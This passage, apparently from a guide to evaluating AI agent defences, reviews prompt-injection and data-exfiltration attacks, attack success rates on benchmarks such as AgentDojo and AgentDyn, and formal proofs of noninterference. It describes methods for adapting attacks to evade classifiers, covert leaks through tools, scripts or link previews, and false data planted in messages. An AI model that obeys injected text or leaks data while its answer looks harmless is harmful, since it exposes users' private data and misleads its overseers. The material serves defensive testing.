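Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 69.3% of cases without a defence and 12.7% with SafeFlow. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. When agents could pass only three of the seven labels to each other, 22.8% of attacks succeeded, nearly twice the rate with all seven. SafeFlow added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

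Attacks that tried to hide the evidence succeeded in 20.9% to 24.5% of cases, and the most successful ones disguised the tool or the recipient. The code applies its rules the same way every time, but it depends on a model to recognise what is sensitive. A system that labels data by its source doesn't have this weakness. Many of the test cases were harmful requests from the user, so the percentages don't predict how often a stranger's attack on an assistant like Ana's would succeed.

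### Wrong labels and calls that bypass the checkpoint

To audit labels, the tester puts a different invented word in each source and has the agent read every source once. The tester then checks whether the label on each result, including attachments and nested fields, matches the intended grant. Next, the tester connects a new tool without declaring anything about it. If the agent treats the tool's results as public, every forgotten declaration in the real system is a possible leak.

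Mislabelled values are harder to spot. If someone has stored a Social Security number under "date of birth", GAAP checks the permissions granted for the date of birth and may release the number. To prevent this, GAAP relies on the user, who enters or confirms each value but can make mistakes.

Calls that bypass the checkpoint don't appear in its log. *Silent Egress* (2026) measures leaks by the network traffic an agent produces, because an agent can send data out through a tool while its written answer looks harmless. A tester can record traffic outside the agent's software and match each connection to an approved call. An unmatched connection means something bypassed the checkpoint, such as a script the agent wrote or a link preview that loaded automatically. The remedy is to cut off network access for everything except the checkpoint.

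The test should include a tool that does more than it declares. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, FIDES, RTBAS and CaMeL all trust the tools' code. If a calendar tool secretly uploads each entry, the data leaks even when every entry is labeled correctly. AgentBound limits the damage by running each tool in a container that can reach only a fixed list of addresses.

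### Harm within the rules

An agent can follow every rule and still do harm. If Ana lets the agent share time slots from her mail with her employer, the stranger's false message about a moved appointment can give the employer the wrong day. Likewise, if the rules require trusted data for the recipient but not for the text, a doctored web page could falsify a summary sent to a colleague.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats such false data, including false payment details, as a type of attack separate from prompt injection. The data contains no instructions, so a filter that searches for instructions will miss it.

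The agent may also take an action that the user permits in general but didn't want this time. In Dongol's example, an assistant is allowed to send its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and an injected instruction gets it to send the calendar to someone who didn't ask. This doesn't violate Dongol's security criterion, because the attacker could have got the same data by asking for a meeting.

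The tester checks for such harm by changing the untrusted text while keeping the private data the same in both accounts. If a permitted reader receives a different date, amount or conclusion, outsiders can influence that part of the message. Requiring trusted data for the whole message would prevent this, but SPA's completion rates show how much work that would block. *SPA* suggests requiring it only for specific arguments, or letting a value count as trusted after an explicit check. For example, the software could check an appointment against the clinic's booking system. For the rest of the message, it can tell the reader where each statement came from.

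### What to measure

A system that refuses every call never leaks, as Dongol points out, so a count of leaks means little by itself. A useful test report has four measurements:

- forbidden flows, under attacks adapted to the system's defence
- tasks completed without an attack
- approvals or other interventions per completed task
- money and time per task

The first should count every call that sends data to someone without a grant, including calls the agent makes by mistake. A benchmark that only checks whether an attacker reached a goal would miss those mistakes.

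The attacks need adapting because a defence may recognise only the wording of known ones. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model rewrite attacks for each agent and defence. The model sees the five best attempts so far with the number of times each succeeded, suggests why some failed, and writes a new one. It gets six rounds and learns only whether an attack worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo tasks changed as follows:

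| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier that filters injected text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that filters injected text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits calls to a plan, with a model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

CaMeL and ROPE both track where data came from. If their rules are correct, they resist rewording, because new wording doesn't change a label. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

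*AutoDojo* also shows why it helps to test the agent without its defence and to include vague requests. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence would have looked excellent on that model. Attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request was vague and left the choice of action to a document or web page, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests.

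### What AgentDojo and AgentDyn can show

AgentDojo can show whether a defence stops known attacks and how many routine tasks it blocks. Most of its 97 routine tasks suit systems that plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 require the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues, using a different criterion, counted 20 in which the next step depends on untrusted content.

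AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, which its developers combined with 28 attack goals into 560 test cases. The agent has to revise its plan in every task. Every task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail. With GPT-4o, the results were:

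| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's record of zero successful attacks means little here because it completed no tasks. AgentDyn measures usefulness better than security, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its attacks are weak against the newest models. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results leave out the approvals a real product would need.

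Neither benchmark can test grants like Ana's. Stanley and colleagues point out that both put private data directly into the user's request and don't specify which item may go to whom. A buyer needs a test set built for this purpose, like the one they made for GAAP, with a table that lists each test account's grants, and tasks designed to get the agent to violate those grants.

### Zero successes and proofs

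If 949 attacks drawn at random from a larger set all fail, the success rate for that set could still be about 0.3%, and a real attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones, so the 0% success rate of the fixed attacks was due to the choice of attacks rather than the strength of the defence.

A proof can cover every possible wording of an injection, provided its assumptions hold. Dongol's proof applies to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never follows injected text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. Dongol proves that the agent is secure in this sense if the software permanently withdraws every tool an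 injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The proof is written in Isabelle, so a computer can check it.

The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on private data, that a trusted interpreter runs the plan, and that the attacker can't see timing. It excludes multi-agent systems, tools whose replies depend on the query, such as an attacker's search engine, and agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, like Ana's original assistant. An agent that needs to reply after reading its mail would lose its mail tool under this rule.

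A tester with a list of assumptions can check each one in the actual product, for example by using recorded traffic to see whether a withdrawn tool is unreachable. A fixed set of failed attacks does not provide such a list.

A proof also covers only the rules that someone has written. Garby and colleagues built their agent on an interpreter with a computer-checked proof of noninterference, but attacks still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only flows that the labels forbid. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful whenever the attacker's goal is achieved, even if no label forbade it.
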